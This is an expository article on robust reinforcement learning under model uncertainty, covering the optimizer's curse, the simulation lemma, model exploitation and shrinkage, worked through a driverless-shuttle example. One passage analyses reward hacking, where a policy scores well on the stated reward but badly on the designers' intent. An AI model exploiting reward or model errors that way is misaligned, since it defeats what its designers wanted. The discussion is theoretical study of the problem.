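# Robust decision-making by learned policies under uncertainty about the environment

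## Learned policies, world models and what is uncertain about them

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act from the rewards that its actions bring. The program learns a policy, which is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. For example, a video app has a policy for choosing the next clip, and a driverless car has one for steering and acceleration (Gilbert, Dean and colleagues, *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports*, 2022). Trying out actions in the real environment takes time and can do harm, so the program often works from an estimate of the environment instead. That estimate is wrong in places, so a policy that looks excellent according to the estimate may do badly in the real environment. Robust decision-making is the attempt to find policies that do well despite these errors. Economists have studied the same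 difficulty since at least the 1980s, in agents who act on an estimated law of motion, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026). They call this learning without rational expectations.

### The Markov decision process

The standard mathematical description of an agent in an environment is the Markov decision process. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, build it from five parts:

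- a set of states *s*, the situations in which the agent can find itself;
- a set of actions *a*;
- transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), which give the chance that the next state is s′ after action *a* in state *s*;
- a reward r(s, a), a number that they scale to lie between 0 and 1;
- a discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, by which a reward loses weight for every step of delay.

"Markov" refers to the assumption that the current state contains all the information from the past that is relevant to the future. For a car, position and speed may be enough.

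The value of a policy in a given state is the total discounted reward the agent can expect if it starts there and follows the policy. An immediate reward counts in full, the next is multiplied by γ, the one after that by γ², and so on. Since no single reward exceeds 1, no value exceeds 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ). This number, the effective horizon, indicates how far ahead rewards still matter. With γ = 0.9 it is 10, and a reward's weight halves after about 7 steps. With γ = 0.99 it is 100, and the weight halves after about 69 steps.

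At least one policy has the highest possible value from every state at once. An agent that knows the transition probabilities can find it by working with the equation

V(s) = max over *a* of [ r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ],

where the sum runs over all next states s′. In words, the best value of a state is the reward of the best action plus the discounted average value of wherever that action leads. Value iteration, a classical method, starts from any guess for V and applies the right-hand side again and again. Each pass shrinks the largest remaining error at least by the factor γ, so the number of passes grows roughly with the effective horizon. Computation is therefore not the main obstacle in a process of moderate size. The obstacle is that the agent seldom knows P.

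### Estimating the environment

A world model is the agent's estimate of how each action changes the environment's state, and usually also of the rewards. When there are few states and actions, the agent can estimate the transition probabilities by counting. Suppose operators have twenty recordings of a driverless shuttle keeping its speed as it approaches a crossing where a pedestrian stands at the kerb. If the pedestrian stepped out in two of them, the estimated probability of stepping out is 2/20, or 0.1. *A View of the Certainty-Equivalence Method for PAC RL* (Kalyanakrishnan, Shah and Guguloth, 2025) gives the general rule: divide the number of observed transitions to the next state s′ by N, the number of times the agent tried the action in the current state. This is the maximum likelihood estimate, which makes the observed data most probable.

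Counting fails when the state is a camera image, because no image recurs exactly. Engineers instead train a neural network that takes the current state and an action and returns a distribution over next states. If the agent sees only part of the environment, another network compresses the history of observations into a substitute for the state. *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to an early control system by Jürgen Schmidhuber, in which a separate module learned to predict future inputs from past inputs and actions. In 2018 Ha and Schmidhuber showed that an agent could train entirely inside simulations that its own network generated. The later Dreamer programs learned many tasks in this way, and MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, learned to predict only the quantities that its planning needed. Replacing counts with networks makes missing data harder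 to notice. A table of counts shows N = 0 for a state-action pair without data, whereas a network returns a prediction for that pair in the same format as for any other. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a text on robot control, warns that accurate models are hard to learn for systems with many dimensions, non-linear behaviour and chance.

The simplest way to use an estimated model is certainty equivalence, which means choosing the policy that would be best if the model were exactly right. Suppose that the state after the crossing is worth 1 if the pedestrian waited and 0 if she stepped out and forced an emergency stop, while slowing down leads for certain to a state worth 0.85. (Discounting makes no difference here.) With the estimated probability of 0.1 that she steps out, keeping speed is worth 0.9, so the certainty-equivalent policy keeps speed. If the true probability is 0.2, keeping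 speed is worth only 0.8 and the shuttle should slow down. The operators would not have to be especially unlucky to make this error, since with a true probability of 0.2, twenty trials produce two or fewer emergency stops about one time in five. Keeping speed would then be an example of model exploitation, which means preferring a policy because of an error in the model when another policy would do better in the true environment.

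The theory repeatedly uses two measures of the distance between a true distribution and an estimated one. The total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities the two distributions give to any one event. The Kullback-Leibler divergence of P from Q is the average, under P, of the logarithm of the ratio between an outcome's probability under P and its probability under Q. In the shuttle example, where the true probability is 0.2 and the estimate is 0.1, the total variation distance is 0.1 and the divergence of the truth from the estimate is about 0.044. If the pedestrian had waited in all twenty recordings, the estimate would have been 0. The total variation distance would then be only 0.2, but the divergence would be infinite, because the model would give zero probability to something that can happen. Chen and colleagues note that twice the square of the total variation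 distance never exceeds the divergence, so a small divergence guarantees a small total variation distance.

*Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model is Minimax Optimal* (2019) proves that, for high accuracy, no method needs substantially fewer samples than certainty equivalence in the worst case. The number required grows in proportion to the number of state-action pairs and to the cube of the effective horizon, so doubling the horizon requires about eight times the data for the same error. But the proof assumes that the agent can query a simulator of the true environment at will, and that it samples every action in every state equally often. Records of past behaviour rarely offer such even coverage. They contain many examples of what people or machines habitually did and few of other actions, which a new policy may depend on.

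### Chance, lack of knowledge and misspecification

The shuttle's operators can be uncertain about the crossing in several ways. Even if they knew that one pedestrian in ten steps out, they would not know whether the next one will. This uncertainty due to chance is called aleatoric uncertainty. They may also not know whether the true probability is 0.1 or 0.2. This is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of data or knowledge, and more recordings reduce it. Certainty equivalence fully accounts for aleatoric uncertainty, because the planning equation averages over next states, but it ignores epistemic uncertainty. An estimate of 0.1 leads to the same plan whether it is based on twenty recordings or twenty thousand.

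Whether uncertainty counts as chance or as lack of knowledge depends on the model. A coin toss is usually treated as chance, but *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) points out that someone who knew the coin's full physical state could predict the result better than by guessing. More generally, according to *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026), a richer model can capture as structure what a simpler one treats as irreducible noise.

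This matters in practice when the model is too simple. Suppose that 0.1 is the correct overall rate at the crossing, but that one pedestrian in seven is a child, and children step out with probability 0.4 and adults with probability 0.05. A model with a single state, "pedestrian at the kerb", cannot represent this difference. Its estimate settles at 0.1 however much data the operators collect, and the policy keeps speed for everyone, with an average value of 0.9. A policy that slowed down for children and kept speed for adults would have an average value of about 0.94. The operators' model is misspecified, meaning that the truth is not among the hypotheses it allows.

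Data from the shuttle's own journeys may not reveal the mistake. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* describes a loop in which the agent plans with its model, acts, and revises the model using the resulting data. The agent can settle on a model that fits the data its own policy generates, and if the true model is not among its hypotheses, the resulting policy may not be the best one. The shuttle, with its steady 0.1, has settled on such a model.

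A learning problem is realizable when the true environment is among the hypotheses that the agent considers. Much of decision theory assumes this. Cerreia-Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2020), in *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*, trace the convention to the statistician Abraham Wald's 1950 work and call it questionable, since a model is by nature a simplification. Formenti (2026), in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*, adopts a vocabulary from economics that separates failures of realizability from other kinds of uncertainty. "Risk" is uncertainty about outcomes given one probability distribution, "ambiguity" is uncertainty about which distribution in a stated set is correct, and "misspecification" is the possibility that none of them is. Misspecification is also a lack of knowledge, but more data alone does not remove it, because data can narrow down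 a set of hypotheses without adding the missing one.

An agent may also be unable to put probabilities on what it doesn't know. Formenti recounts an experiment that Daniel Ellsberg proposed in 1961. An urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown split. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, but would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single set of probabilities fits both choices, because the first implies that black is less likely than red and the second that it is more likely. Each time, people choose the bet whose odds they know. Uncertainty is called Knightian, after the economist Frank Knight, when an agent has no grounds for assigning probabilities. The urn is a mild case, since the number of black balls must be between 0 and 60. In a severe case, the agent doubts whether its list of variables and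 categories is adequate. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) treats this as a separate category, ontological uncertainty.

### How an environment can respond

So far we have assumed that the shuttle's crossing has one true set of transition probabilities, regardless of what the operators know about it. Whether this assumption holds depends on how the environment responds to the agent.

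The most familiar kind of response appears in the state that follows an action. The pedestrian crosses if she sees the shuttle slow down and mostly waits if it keeps its speed. P(s′ | s, a) has a separate entry for each case, so every Markov decision process already includes such responses, even when they come from another person.

An environment can also adapt over time to a policy in use. After some months the townspeople notice that the shuttles nearly always slow down, and they begin to step out without looking. For the same state and the same action of keeping speed, the probability that a pedestrian steps out rises from one in ten to perhaps three in ten. *Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2022) models such changes by making the transition probabilities and rewards functions of the deployed policy. Its examples include pedestrians around autonomous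 vehicles and recommender systems that change both who uses a platform and how they use it. The field has taken its name from the paper's title. *Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments* (Rank, Triantafyllou and colleagues, 2024) covers gradual change by letting the current environment depend on its own previous dynamics as well as on the policy.

Finally, something in the environment may predict what the policy will do before the agent acts. Insurers make such predictions about new drivers when they quote a price. An insurer covering the shuttle could run the shuttle's software in a simulator, see how it would behave in emergencies and set the premium before the first journey. The premium would then depend on what the policy would do in states that the shuttle may never reach. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues study learning in such settings in *Reinforcement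 Learning in Newcomblike Environments*. The settings are named after Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in which a predictor decides whether to put money in a box based on a forecast of the player's choice.

An environment is policy-dependent if its transition or reward rules change with the policy itself, and not only with the actions taken. One can test for this by comparing two policies that choose the same action in the current state and differ only in other states. In a Markov decision process, both policies give the same reward and the same distribution over next states. If townspeople adapt to the policy or an insurer predicts it, the reward or the distribution can differ.

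Fewer children use the crossing during school holidays, whatever the shuttle does, and the operators can account for this by estimating a separate table for each season. *Performative Reinforcement Learning with Linear Markov Decision Process* (2024) distinguishes shifts like this, which would have happened anyway, from shifts that the policy induces. Seasonal tables don't cover policy-induced shifts, because they don't show how pedestrians would behave under a policy that nobody has yet deployed.

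Enlarging the state can sometimes recover a fixed transition rule. If the state includes how far the townspeople trust the shuttles, and their trust changes with what they see the shuttles do, then their adaptation becomes one more transition. But no sensor can read trust, and it changes over months, while the shuttle plans over seconds. Enlarging the state helps less with the insurer, because she bases her forecast on the software itself, which is not contained in any record of past states and actions.

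## Why optimising against an estimated model overstates a policy's value

An optimiser picks the policy with the highest estimated value, so it tends to pick one whose value is overestimated, even when the estimates are right on average. Suppose operators use twenty recordings of a crossing to decide whether a shuttle should keep its speed or slow down. If the recordings make keeping speed look better than it is, the shuttle keeps its speed and earns less than the operators expected. If they make it look worse than it is, the shuttle slows down and nobody notices the error.

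### The optimizer's curse

Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. They consider a decision maker who estimates the value of several options and chooses the one with the highest estimate. Each estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions would equal the option's true value. But an option is more likely to be chosen when its value is overestimated, so the chosen option's estimate is too high on average. They call this average excess the expected disappointment.

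In the simplest example, every option has a true value of 0, and each estimate adds independent normal noise with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate is then 0.56 on average with two options, 0.85 with three, 1.54 with ten and about 3.2 with a thousand. It keeps growing as options are added, but more slowly.

*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof that doesn't assume a normal distribution. Let A be the option with the highest estimate and B the option that is truly best. A's estimate is at least as high as B's, and A's true value is at most B's, so the error in A's estimate (estimate minus true value) is at least as large as the error in B's. Which option is truly best doesn't depend on the noise, so B's error averages zero, and A's error therefore averages zero or more.

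When all the options are worth 0, the decision maker has a wrong forecast but loses nothing by picking one option over another. A wrong choice loses value only when the true values differ, and then the expected disappointment is smaller because the best option is chosen more often. Smith and Winkler tried three options worth −Δ, 0 and Δ. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) replaced their original figures for this case, which were too low because of a faulty simulation. With Δ = 1, the decision maker picks the best option 73% of the time and the expected disappointment is 0.54, compared with 0.22 in the 2006 paper. With Δ = 2, the figures are 92% and 0.21. Ben-Haim's notes still reproduce the uncorrected numbers.

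The shuttle example also shows that the error in a policy's forecast value can differ from the loss caused by choosing the wrong action. Suppose again that the true probability of a pedestrian stepping out is 0.2, so keeping speed is worth 0.8 and slowing down 0.85. Over many sets of twenty recordings, the estimated value of keeping speed averages exactly 0.8, but the apparent value of the certainty-equivalent policy exceeds its true value by about 0.025 on average (if the shuttle slows down when the two estimates tie). The excess all comes from the sets with two or fewer emergency stops, about one in five, because only then does the policy keep speed. The average loss from choosing wrongly is smaller, about 0.01, because keeping speed is only 0.05 worse than slowing down.

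Errors that all options share do less damage. Smith and Winkler give the example of rival plans for developing an oil field, which all depend on one estimate of how much oil is there. If that estimate is too high, every plan looks better, and their order may not change. Policies in a world model often share errors too, because many of them pass through the same states. A thousand policies therefore don't give a thousand independent estimates, and the figure of 3.2 is usually too high. Smith and Winkler's remedy, covered in the next section, is to combine each estimate with a prior one.

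### The winner's curse in policy learning

When a policy chooses separately for each person, the optimiser selects from a new set of noisy estimates each time. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2025) studied this problem in *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization*. The term "winner's curse" comes from auctions, where the bidder who most overestimates a prize tends to win it. They used data from a trial of flu-vaccination reminders that randomly assigned about 680,000 customers of a US pharmacy chain to one of 22 text messages or to no message. They trained a model on 474,667 patients to predict how each would respond to each message, then chose the message with the best predicted response for every patient. The model predicted that this policy would raise the vaccination rate by 20%. On 203,429 patients whose outcomes were not used to train the model, the estimated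 improvement was 3.5% and was not statistically significant.

The estimate on unseen patients used inverse propensity weighting. This method weights each trial patient's outcome by the probability that the new policy would send the message the patient received, divided by the probability that the trial would send it. The estimate is unbiased but can be very noisy. A policy that chooses one message per patient gives zero weight to everyone who received a different one. Only about 4.5% of the test patients, some 9,000 people, had received the message the optimised policy would have chosen.

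Bastani and colleagues therefore optimise both the expected improvement and the expected z-score, which is the improvement divided by its standard error. They compute the range of policies for which neither can be raised without lowering the other. The range runs from the policy with the highest predicted improvement to one that stays close to the trial's random assignment and makes small changes that are easy to confirm. Almost all of these policies are stochastic, giving several messages a positive probability. In the vaccination data, one such policy had about the same estimated improvement of 3.5%, but this time it was significant at the 95% level. A more cautious policy had about half the improvement and was significant at the 99% level.

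The new method's estimated gain was the same, only easier to tell apart from zero, so these results don't show that the method finds better messages for patients. Bastani and colleagues acknowledge that the model's predictions also remained far too optimistic for every policy in the range.

The second experiment isolates the curse more cleanly because its outcomes were simulated. In it, an agency assigns refugees to different places, and the outcome is whether they find work. In one version, each refugee's chance of finding work was the same everywhere, so no assignment could raise employment. The trained model still predicted large gains from reassigning people. Test data showed that this prediction was false, as in the vaccination study. Checking against test data corrects the estimate of a policy's value, but if the policy is poor, the operators still have to find another one.

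### How errors grow over a sequence of decisions

Each reminder was a single decision, whereas a shuttle makes many in a row. The planning equation takes a maximum over actions in every state, and the value of each action includes the maxima from later states. An upward bias can therefore enter at each stage and pass back to earlier ones. Statisticians encountered similar nested choices in decision trees. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, mentions an article on multilevel decision trees that appeared a year after Smith and Winkler's and used a similar Bayesian analysis.

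Sequences bring a further problem, which exists even for a policy that nobody has optimised. The simulation lemma, due to the computer scientists Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh, limits how far an error in the model can distort a policy's value. Take two models with the same rewards, scaled between 0 and 1. Let d be the largest total variation distance between their next-state distributions, over all states and actions, and let h = 1/(1 − γ) be the effective horizon. In a common form of the lemma, the two values of any policy differ by at most

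d · h · (h − 1).

At any one step, the two models disagree about at most a share d of the probability. That share may lead to a good state in one model and a bad one in the other, and the values of two states can differ by as much as h. One step of disagreement therefore changes the policy's value by at most d · h, discounted by γ because it concerns the next state. The disagreement can recur at every step, and the discounted number of steps is also h, so the total is at most γ · d · h², which equals d · h · (h − 1). The bound grows roughly with the square of the horizon because a longer horizon allows more disagreements and lets each one affect more future reward.

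With d = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, the bound is 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 10. With γ = 0.99 it is 99 on a scale from 0 to 100, which rules out almost nothing. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, point out that the original bound becomes vacuous at the large discount factors that practitioners often use. They prove the best possible version, which divides the expression above by 1 + (h − 1)d because an agent can't lose the same future reward twice. For d = 0.01 the limits become about 0.83 at γ = 0.9 and about 50 at γ = 0.99, so the error can still be half the scale when the model is wrong about only one transition in a hundred.

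Arumugam, Abel and colleagues (2018) prove in *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* that the certainty-equivalent policy falls short of the truly best policy by at most twice the model's largest error in estimating any policy's value. The factor of two arises because the model may undervalue the best policy by that amount and overvalue the chosen one by as much. At γ = 0.9 and d = 0.01, the loss is therefore at most about 1.65 out of 10.

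They also restate a bound for a model built from n samples of each state-action pair. For rewards up to 1, it limits the loss, with probability at least 1 − p, to

2h² · √( ln(2SAK/p) / 2n ),

where S, A and K are the numbers of states, actions and candidate policies. The number of policies appears only inside a logarithm under a square root. The expected disappointment in Smith and Winkler's example grows in much the same way with the number of options, and for a related reason: with more candidates, the largest error among them is bigger, but only slowly so. The horizon matters far more in this formula. Doubling it requires sixteen times the data for the same guarantee, twice as much as under the sharper 2019 result on certainty equivalence. Arumugam and colleagues call the underlying problem "planner overfitting", and they confirm earlier findings that planning with a shorter horizon can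 reduce it.

### Reversed rankings

A model with large errors can still lead to good decisions if it puts the policies in the right order. If it overstates every value by 5, the best policy remains the best. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) accordingly defines model exploitation through rankings. Two models are exploitable, for a given task and set of policies, if the set contains a pair of policies that the models rank in opposite ways. In symbols, there are policies π and π′ for which

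J₁(π) > J₁(π′) and J₂(π′) > J₂(π),

where J₁ and J₂ are the values under the two models. One of the models is normally the true environment and the other the agent's estimate.

The paper's main theorem shows that such pairs are nearly unavoidable when the set of policies is rich enough. Any two models are exploitable on every policy set that contains an open subset, meaning that the set includes some policy and every policy whose action probabilities are close enough to its own. The theorem excludes models that give every policy the same value and pairs of models that rank all policies identically. The set of all policies contains an open subset. So does the set of all policies within a fixed margin of the best, however small the margin, so the theorem still applies when the search is confined to good policies.

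A route with two crossings shows how the reversal arises. At crossing A, a pedestrian steps out with probability 0.1, so keeping speed is worth 0.90, which is 0.05 more than slowing down. At crossing B, the true probability is 0.13 and keeping speed is worth only 0.02 more than slowing down, but the model uses 0.1 at both crossings. The table shows the gain of three policies over always slowing down, without discounting.

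| Keeps speed at A | Keeps speed at B | Gain according to the model | True gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% of the time | 30% of the time | 0.045 | 0.036 |
| 40% of the time | 60% of the time | 0.050 | 0.032 |
| always | always | 0.100 | 0.070 |

The second policy has a higher value than the first under the model, but its true value is lower. The theorem's proof finds such pairs by comparing gradients. The gradient of a value is the direction of change in the action probabilities that raises the value fastest. Here the model's gradient is (0.05, 0.05) and the true one is (0.05, 0.02). Because they point in different directions, some change to the policy raises one value and lowers the other. One example is to reduce the probability of keeping speed at A and increase it by a somewhat larger amount at B. A small step in such a direction produces a reversed pair. If the gradients point in exactly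 opposite directions, any small step along either gradient produces one.

The remaining possibility is that the gradients point the same way throughout the open subset. Because a policy's value is a ratio of two polynomials in its action probabilities, this agreement extends from the subset to the whole policy space. Any two policies with equal value in the first model can be joined by a path along which that value stays constant. Because the gradients point the same way, the value in the second model also stays constant along this path. The second value therefore depends only on the first and rises with it, so the two models rank all policies identically, which is one of the cases the theorem excludes.

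But the theorem shows only that a reversed pair exists, not that an optimiser will choose the worse policy in it. In the example, always keeping the shuttle's speed is the best policy under both the model and the true environment. An optimiser would choose that policy, so the error at crossing B would only inflate the forecast. The difference in value between reversed policies may also be tiny, as it is here. The optimizer's curse is better evidence of an actual problem for optimisers, since it concerns the option they pick.

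### Finite policy sets and reward hacking

The operators often choose from a short list of policies. The theorem doesn't apply then, because a finite list contains no open subset. Reversals are still possible, as the first two rows of the table show, but not if the model is accurate enough. The model can't reverse the order of two policies whose values differ by more than twice the limit in the simulation lemma.

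The paper nevertheless reports a negative result for finite policy sets, based on a comparison with reward hacking, in which a policy scores well on the reward that designers wrote down but badly on what they wanted. In 2022, Joar Skalse and colleagues defined reward hacking as a reversed ranking of policies under two reward functions. They proved that on a finite policy set, under mild conditions, any reward function has a partner that ranks the policies differently without reversing any pair, for instance by scoring two policies equally where the original separates them. No such guarantee holds for transition models. The paper's counterexample has two states and three policies. One policy earns the full reward in both states, another earns it in only one, and the third earns nothing in either. The three come in the same order whatever the transition probabilities, so no model has a partner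 that ranks them differently. The guarantee fails in this example, but the operators are safe because errors in the transition probabilities can't change the ranking. Which finite sets allow such partners is an open question.

Model exploitation and reward hacking are otherwise closely related. Any case of model exploitation can be turned into a case of reward hacking by keeping the true environment and constructing a faulty reward that favours the state-action pairs the worse policy visits more often. The converse doesn't hold. If rewards depend only on the action and the policies ignore the state, transitions don't affect value, so errors in them can't cause model exploitation, though a wrong reward can still cause reward hacking. The gradient argument covers both problems and recovers the 2022 theorem on reward hacking for policy sets with an open subset. The 2022 proof didn't carry over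 to world models because value is linear in the rewards but not in the transition probabilities.

### The safe horizon

Since small reversals hardly matter, the paper also defines a tolerance e. Two models are e-exploitable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite ways and each does so by a margin greater than e. This can't happen as long as the effective horizon is no longer than

H = [ (1 + e) + √( (1 − e)² + 4e/d ) ] / 2,

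where d is again the largest total variation distance between the models. The formula follows from Lobel and Parr's version of the simulation lemma. A reversal with both margins above e requires the models to disagree about the two policies by more than 2e in total. They must then disagree about at least one of them by more than e, and H is the horizon at which the lemma first permits this.

With a tolerance of e = 1, the largest reward a single step can bring, and a model error of d = 0.01, the square root is √(0 + 400) = 20. This gives H = (2 + 20)/2 = 11, which corresponds to a discount factor of 1 − 1/11, or about 0.909. Planning about ten times as far, with H = 101, would require a model error of 0.0001, a hundredfold reduction.

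The guarantee still allows the optimiser to pick the worse of two policies when one is truly much better but the model rates them almost equal. This doesn't count as e-exploitation, because the model's margin between them is below e. Combined with the result of Arumugam and colleagues, the safe horizon limits the loss of a certainty-equivalent policy to 2e, which in the example is 2 out of a possible 11.

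The formula can also be far too cautious. It gives the longest horizon that is safe for every pair of models with the same d, but most pairs are not the worst case. The distance between two models is therefore a poor guide to how badly planning with one of them will go wrong. The paper works out four examples with three states, γ = 0.9 and policies with a single adjustable probability. In one, the models were 0.81 apart and the largest reversal was 0.66, against a limit of 8.79. In another, the models were closer, at 0.64, but the reversal reached 4.35. A third pair, 0.14 apart, had no reversal.

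The operators don't know d either, because it is a maximum over all states and actions, including those the data never cover. If the shuttle has never braked on ice, the model's prediction for that case could be entirely wrong, and d could be as high as 1. The formula then gives a horizon of H = 1 + e, or 2 when e = 1, however accurate the model is elsewhere. Methods that penalise uncertain predictions try to avoid this by keeping the policy away from such cases.

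## Shrinking the estimated model towards a prior

Shrinkage means moving a data-based estimate towards a prior value, and moving it further when there is less data. An unusually high estimate is often partly due to luck, so a more moderate value tends to be closer to the truth. Shrinkage can correct the forecast value of a policy, or the world model before planning begins.

### The normal case

Suppose that the true values of the available options vary around a mean μ with variance τ², and that each estimate adds noise with variance σ². If both follow normal distributions, the expected true value of an option with estimate x is

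μ + w(x − μ), where w = τ² / (τ² + σ²).

The weight on the data, w, is the prior variance divided by the sum of the prior variance and the noise variance. It is close to 1 when the options really differ and the noise is small, and close to 0 when noise accounts for most of the spread. More observations reduce the noise variance, which raises w.

Smith and Winkler proposed this correction for the optimizer's curse. With ten options, μ = 0 and both variances equal to 1, w is 1/2. The highest of the ten estimates is 2.18 on average, but that option's true value averages only 1.09, so halving the estimate gives the right forecast.

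The correction works because the shrunken estimate is the expected true value given all the data. The decision maker's choice depends only on the data, so learning which option was chosen adds no information. The chosen option's shrunken estimate is therefore right on average, however many options there are. But this average is over many problems whose true values follow the prior. If all ten options are worth 0, the highest raw estimate is 1.54 on average, and halving it still leaves an estimate of 0.77.

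In this example, shrinkage improves the forecast but does not change the choice, because every estimate shrinks by the same factor, which keeps them in the same order. The order can change when some estimates are noisier than others. With μ = 0 and τ² = 1, an estimate of 2 with noise variance 3 shrinks to 0.5, while an estimate of 1.2 with noise variance 1/3 shrinks only to 0.9, so the option with the lower raw estimate is the better choice.

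### Shrinking without a trusted prior

The formula above needs a mean and a variance for the prior. In 1961 the statisticians Willard James and Charles Stein showed that shrinkage can help even when nobody knows them. Zeng, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Shrinking the Variance*, restate the result. Take m independent normal estimates with the same known noise variance σ², choose any fixed point μ, and let D be the sum of the squared distances between the estimates and μ. The James-Stein estimator replaces each estimate x with

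μ + (1 − (m − 2)σ² / D)(x − μ).

If m is at least 3, the expected total squared error is lower than that of the raw estimates, whatever the true values are.

The fraction (m − 2)σ²/D replaces 1 − w. If the true values followed a normal prior around μ, the fraction would equal σ²/(τ² + σ²) on average, so the estimator in effect estimates the prior variance from the spread of the data. A wide spread makes D large and leaves the estimates almost unchanged. With ten estimates, σ² = 1 and true values that all equal μ, shrinkage reduces the expected total error from 10 to 2. The reduction gets smaller as the true values move away from μ, but the expected total error is never higher than it would be without shrinkage.

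The guarantee covers only the total error, so the estimate for a single option whose true value is unusual can get worse. All the estimates shrink by the same factor, so their order again stays the same unless D is so small that the factor becomes negative. In that case, statisticians usually set the factor to zero.

Recent work on training language models uses shrinkage to make the gradient less noisy. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model writes several answers to each prompt, a checker scores them, and the training program subtracts a baseline, usually the prompt's average score, before it updates the model. With only a few answers per prompt, this average is noisy. Zeng and colleagues shrink it towards the average of the whole batch, which reduced the variance of the updates by 11% to 67% in four training runs and leaves the average gradient unchanged. Zhang, Sun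 and colleagues (2026), in *V0.5*, shrink it towards the prediction of a separate value model, and generate more answers when the prediction and the scores conflict. Neither method corrects a world model, because neither estimates how an environment responds to actions.

### Pseudo-counts for transition probabilities

For a world model built from counts, the usual prior is a Dirichlet distribution, which is a probability distribution over lists of probabilities that sum to 1. It has one positive parameter for each possible next state, and each parameter works like a number of imaginary past observations, or pseudo-counts. If the data contain cᵢ transitions to state i and the prior has αᵢ pseudo-counts for it, the expected transition probability is

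(cᵢ + αᵢ) / (n + α),

where n is the total number of observations of that state and action and α is the total number of pseudo-counts.

Suppose an action led to one state three times and to another once. The counts alone give the first state an estimated probability of 0.75. Adding one pseudo-count for each state changes the estimate to 4/6, or about 0.667. This equals a weighted average of the observed frequency, 0.75, and the prior mean, 0.5, with weights of 2/3 and 1/3. With counts of 300 and 100, the same pseudo-counts would lower the estimate only from 0.75 to about 0.749.

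At the shuttle's crossing, a pedestrian stepped out in two of twenty recordings. Adding one pseudo-count for each outcome raises the estimated probability of stepping out from 0.1 to 3/22, or 0.136. Keeping speed then has an estimated value of 0.864, still more than the 0.85 for slowing down, so this weak prior doesn't prevent the error. The prior helps more with outcomes missing from the data. If all twenty pedestrians had waited, the estimate would be 1/22 instead of 0, and its divergence from a true probability of 0.2 would be about 0.16 instead of infinite.

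One pseudo-count per next state can be a strong prior. In an environment with 1,000 states, a state-action pair with twenty observations would get 1,000 pseudo-counts, so the data would have a weight of only about 2%.

Planning with the expected transition probabilities removes the selection bias exactly in a single decision, where an action's value is an average of the values of its outcomes. The correction is only approximate when the same uncertain transition can recur. Suppose a state gives a reward of 1 at every step until the agent leaves it, the discount factor is 0.9, and the probability of staying is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1. The state's value is about 1.8 in the first case and 10 in the second, an average of 5.9, but planning with the expected probability of 0.75 gives only 3.1. Methods that keep the whole distribution over models avoid this error but need much more computation.

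### Shorter horizons and random slips

Planners often use a lower discount factor than the task's own to save computing time, accepting a somewhat worse plan. In 2015, Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues showed in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* that a lower discount factor can produce a better plan when the model is an estimate. A planner that looks less far ahead chooses from fewer policies, because fewer are optimal under at least one possible model, so it has less opportunity to fit the model's errors.

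Their limit on the loss is a sum of two parts. Let h be the effective horizon of the task and h′ the shorter one used for planning. As Arumugam and colleagues restate it, the bound for rewards up to 1 simplifies to

(h − h′) + 2h′² · √( ln(2SAK/p) / 2n ).

The difference h − h′ is the loss from short-sighted planning, which the agent may incur even with a perfect model. The other part is the error bound from the previous section with h′ in place of h, and K now counts only the policies that can be best at the shorter horizon. Shortening the horizon raises the first part and lowers the second. If K stayed the same, the bound would be lowest at a planning horizon proportional to the square root of n, so four times the data would justify doubling the horizon.

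The numbers in the bound are far too cautious. For an environment with ten states, two actions, a discount factor of 0.99 and K at its largest possible value of 1,024, choosing the planning horizon by the bound gives 10 with about 11,000 samples of every state-action pair (at 95% confidence), and the full 100 only with about a million. Arumugam and colleagues repeated an experiment by Jiang's group on random environments of this size, with data sets of 5, 10, 20 or 50 trajectories of ten steps each, which is at most 25 observations per state-action pair on average. Even with this little data, intermediate discount factors gave the best policies, and the best discount factor rose with the amount of data.

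Arumugam and colleagues also tried a different restriction, in which the planner finds the best policy on the assumption that the agent will take a random action with some small probability e. The agent then carries out that policy without the random actions. A plan that depends on a precise sequence of moves loses much of its value when any move may go wrong, so this assumption discourages reliance on fine details of the model. In the random environments, as with lower discount factors, planning for some random actions helped, and the best value of e fell as data increased.

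The two restrictions lead to nearly the same theoretical loss. Arumugam and colleagues prove that the best policy with slips falls short of the best policy without them by at most e · h · h′, where h′ is the horizon for the discount factor (1 − e)γ. In the bound by Jiang's group, the term for the loss from short-sighted planning with that discount factor is γ · e · h · h′, which is almost the same when γ is close to 1.

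### One form for the three methods

Rathnam, Murphy and Doshi-Velez (2021), in *Comparison and Unification of Three Regularization Methods in Batch Reinforcement Learning*, show that all these methods amount to the same operation on the world model. Write P̂ for the matrix of estimated transition probabilities for an action, with one row for each current state. Each method replaces it with

(1 − e) P̂ + e M,

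and they differ only in the second matrix M and in what determines the weight e.

| Method | Second matrix M | Weight e |
|---|---|---|
| Dirichlet prior | the prior's expected transition probabilities | α / (n + α) |
| Lower discount factor γ′ | zeros | (γ − γ′) / γ |
| Random slips | the average of the estimated matrices for all actions | the probability of a slip |

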